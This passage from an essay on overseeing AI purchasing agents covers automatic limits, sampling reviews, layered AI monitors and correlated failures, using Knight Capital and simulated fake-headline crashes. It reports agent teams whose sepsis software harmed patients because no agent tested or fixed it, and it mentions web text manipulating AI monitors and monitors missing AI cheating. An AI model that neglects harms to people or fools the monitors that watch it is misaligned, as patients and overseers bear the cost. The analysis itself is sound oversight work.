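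The second failure, at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, came from a faulty software update. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff were on duty throughout. Before the market opened, the system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When staff stepped in, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

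*Illusion of Control* cites both cases as evidence that people can't intervene effectively at this speed. That seems right, but at Knight a simple automatic limit would have helped more than faster staff. American regulators had adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors. They later fined Knight for breaking it, partly because the firm's capital limits weren't connected to anything that could stop an order.

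Exchanges have also added trading pauses for individual stocks. If a large American company's share price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in the stock normally stops for five minutes.

Wang and Saxena tested how such safeguards would cope with AI agents. They gave three AI models a fake headline about a company whose shares the models held, and all three sold everything. The models did the same when shown the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made decisions the way these models had. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run, and the exchange's pause didn't start in any of 300 runs. The agents' orders all arrived within one decision cycle, so the crash may have been too quick for the pause to start. An automatic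 freeze on orders and hard loss limits, both outside the AI models, prevented the crashes.

Few designs seem to include such controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the AI model. Code was published for seven of them, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Commercial firms may well be more careful, but Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

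Limits and halts carry over well to a company's own shopping agents, because the company can freeze them all, but less well to agents that deal with strangers. An exchange sees every order and can stop trading for everyone, under rules its members have accepted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts shared environments of this kind with open ones, where agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Many x402 payments are close to the open case, and nobody can pause every seller or cancel a morning's trades if something goes wrong.

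Shopping also has no warning as obvious as a falling share price. If a million agents bought the wrong rice, the first sign might be an unusual rise in one brand's sales that week.

### How many transactions people need to check

Sampling can find such patterns with surprisingly little work. If a fault affects a share *p* of transactions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transactions include at least one faulty one is:

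chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Share of transactions with the fault | Transactions to review | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 83 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8,300 hours |

The formula doesn't include the total number of transactions, so to find a fault that affects one in 10,000, people must review about 30,000 transactions whether there are a million or a trillion. Approving each of the 2.2 billion daily transactions in the earlier estimate for 2029 would take about a million reviewers, but fourteen people could review a daily sample of 30,000.

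This depends on the sample being random. An agent or criminal who knew which payments people would check could behave well on those, so people should choose the sample after the payments are made. They can also sample some groups of payments more heavily. If the fault occurs only in payments to new sellers, and these are 1% of all payments, then one in 100 of them is faulty and a sample of 300 from that group is enough.

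The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they catch only a share *s* of the faults, the sample has to grow to 3 ÷ (*p* × *s*). If they caught 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the sample would grow from 30,000 to 220,000. False alarms add more work. A sample of 30,000 would contain about three faulty transactions, but reviewers who wrongly flagged 2% of the good ones would also raise 600 false alarms, and someone would have to study all 603 more carefully.

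The total number of transactions does affect how much damage the fault causes. A sample of 30,000 is 3% of a million transactions, so there are about 33 faulty transactions for every one that reaches a reviewer. With a trillion transactions, there are about 33 million. If each wasted $10, the losses for every faulty transaction reviewed would be about $330 in the first case and $330 million in the second. The sample would reveal the pattern in both cases, but a company or regulator with a trillion transactions would want a much larger or much faster sample.

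Sampling also cannot prevent a single ruinous transaction. If one payment in a million empties the company's account, a random sample of 30,000 has a 3% chance of including it, and the money is already gone by the time a reviewer sees it.

Auditors partly solve this by sampling dollars instead of payments. A company that spent $10 million could count through its payments dollar by dollar and review each payment that contains a 33,333rd dollar. It would review at most 300 payments and have about a 95% chance of finding a fault that affected 1% of the money. Every payment above $33,333 would be reviewed, including the one for the $40,000 part. The grocery agent's one-cent data purchases would almost never be reviewed, which is probably appropriate. The company could review the largest payments before releasing the money, which would bring back approval in advance for only those few payments.

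### Adding automated monitors

Tomašev and colleagues propose a three-tier system. AI monitors watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider instability. A second set of automated systems takes the flagged cases and can temporarily freeze a transaction or account while it collects evidence. Only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases go to human experts. The system requires a tamper-proof record of what agents did, in a standard format that investigators can read.

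The proposal doesn't estimate how many experts it would need. If the first tier flagged one in 1,000 of the 2.2 billion daily transactions, and the second settled 99% of those, people would have to review 22,000 cases a day. That would take about 240 people at four minutes per case, which is about the average time that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants took to check an agent's answer. If the second tier settled only 90%, it would take 2,400. Hard cases could easily need an hour each, which would require 15 times as many people, but even 37,000 experts is a small number for the whole world.

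These experts would also need time to decide what the monitors look for, how long holds last and how much legitimate business the system may block to stop a bad payment. Random samples would help them check these decisions, because reviewing only flagged transactions would not show them what the monitors had missed.

### When monitors share the agents' faults

An AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the agents it watches. If both run on the same model, a planted instruction or a bad supplier that fools the agent might also fool the monitor.

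Using different models should help, but perhaps less than people hope. If two monitors each miss 10% of faulty transactions and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula puts the correlation between their errors at about 0.7. If the two monitors' errors were as correlated, about 7% of faulty transactions would get past both, so the second monitor would add little. Forecasting is a different task, and monitors from different companies might be less alike, but a company should measure how correlated its monitors' errors are before it relies on a second one.

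Simple fixed rules and AI monitors fail in different ways. Text on a web page might manipulate an AI monitor into approving a payment, but it can't override a fixed $5,000 spending cap. The cap would still allow an unwanted $4,000 purchase, which an AI monitor might catch. Combining a rule with an AI monitor is therefore more useful than combining two AI monitors of the same kind.

Tests with known errors can show how good a monitor is. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated how much cheating by AI models a monitor missed by checking it against examples that people had identified by hand. A company could plant faulty purchases, as it might to test human reviewers, and use the same sampling formula. If the monitor catches all 300 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 1% of faults like those. A new kind of fault could still get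 through. The company would also have to repeat the test when it changed models, especially since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A monitor doesn't have to be independent to be useful, which weakens the objection. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

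### Who is responsible for the whole

Monitors can also fail because each treats a problem as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No software could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing more patients and spending more money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest.

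More capable models aren't always worse in teams, though. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a company can't assume that a model will behave well in a team just because it behaves well alone, or in a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically explained 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. The pattern resembles what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, when each bystander leaves an emergency to the others. Like the agents, the model that read the records was a Claude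 model, so it might have missed some of the same problems they did.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with the power to change any part of the system, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. On the news task, this closed only part of the gap for one of the models.

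The agent in charge of safety ran on the same model as its teammates. This suggests that sharing a model was not the main problem on these tasks, although Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test reviewers that ran on a different model. They used only Claude models, and none of the tasks involved buying anything.

If the result carries over to payments, adding monitors could do little good unless one of them is responsible for the total. If one monitor checks the price of each purchase, another the seller and a third the spending limit, a company could buy the same $40,000 part six times, and each monitor would correctly report that its own check had passed.

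### Why the number of agents matters less

A billion agents sound harder to oversee than a thousand, but the number says little about how much could go wrong before someone stops it. A better estimate is:

possible loss = agents affected × spending per minute × minutes until someone stops them

Total exposure matters more than the number of agents. If a million agents each spent a cent a minute on useless data, they would lose $450,000 in 45 minutes. Knight Capital lost about a thousand times as much in the same time because of one faulty system.

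It also matters whether agents make mistakes together. If 10,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000 on any given day, together they lose an average of $10,000 a day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents will fail each day, and more than 25 will fail on the same day about once in 150 years. If the agents all run on the same model and fail together, they lose nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $10 million on the other day.

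Sampling would work well in the first case and badly in the second. In the second, reviewers could check every transaction on the 999 quiet days and find nothing wrong. They would have to look instead for shared causes of failure, such as a common model or news source, or a software update that reaches every agent on the same night. Companies could also test how their agents respond to fake headlines before a criminal uses one, and roll out updates to a few agents at a time.

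Correlated behaviour can do damage even without an attack or a broken rule. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each sale could look sensible to a reviewer who saw it alone. Wang and Saxena also cite a simulation in which more capable models acted more alike, so this problem may grow as agents improve. Agents that buy groceries could similarly rush to buy one product after a false report of a shortage.

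People can repair a mistake found through monitoring only if they find it while it can still be reversed. A household that checks its card statement every month can usually meet the 60-day limit for disputes. An x402 payment becomes final almost at once, so even excellent monitoring comes too late unless it happens before the money moves or a cooling-off period delays the payment.

Payments are also harder to reverse when many go wrong at once. Banks can investigate complaints about a few stolen cards each day, but they would struggle if ten million agents placed the same wrong food order overnight. Shops might already have sent out the food, and someone would have to pay for it.

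Monitoring and sampling alone are therefore best suited to small, reversible purchases from many different sellers, no matter how many agents make them. They are a poor fit for the $40,000 part if the supplier won't take it back.
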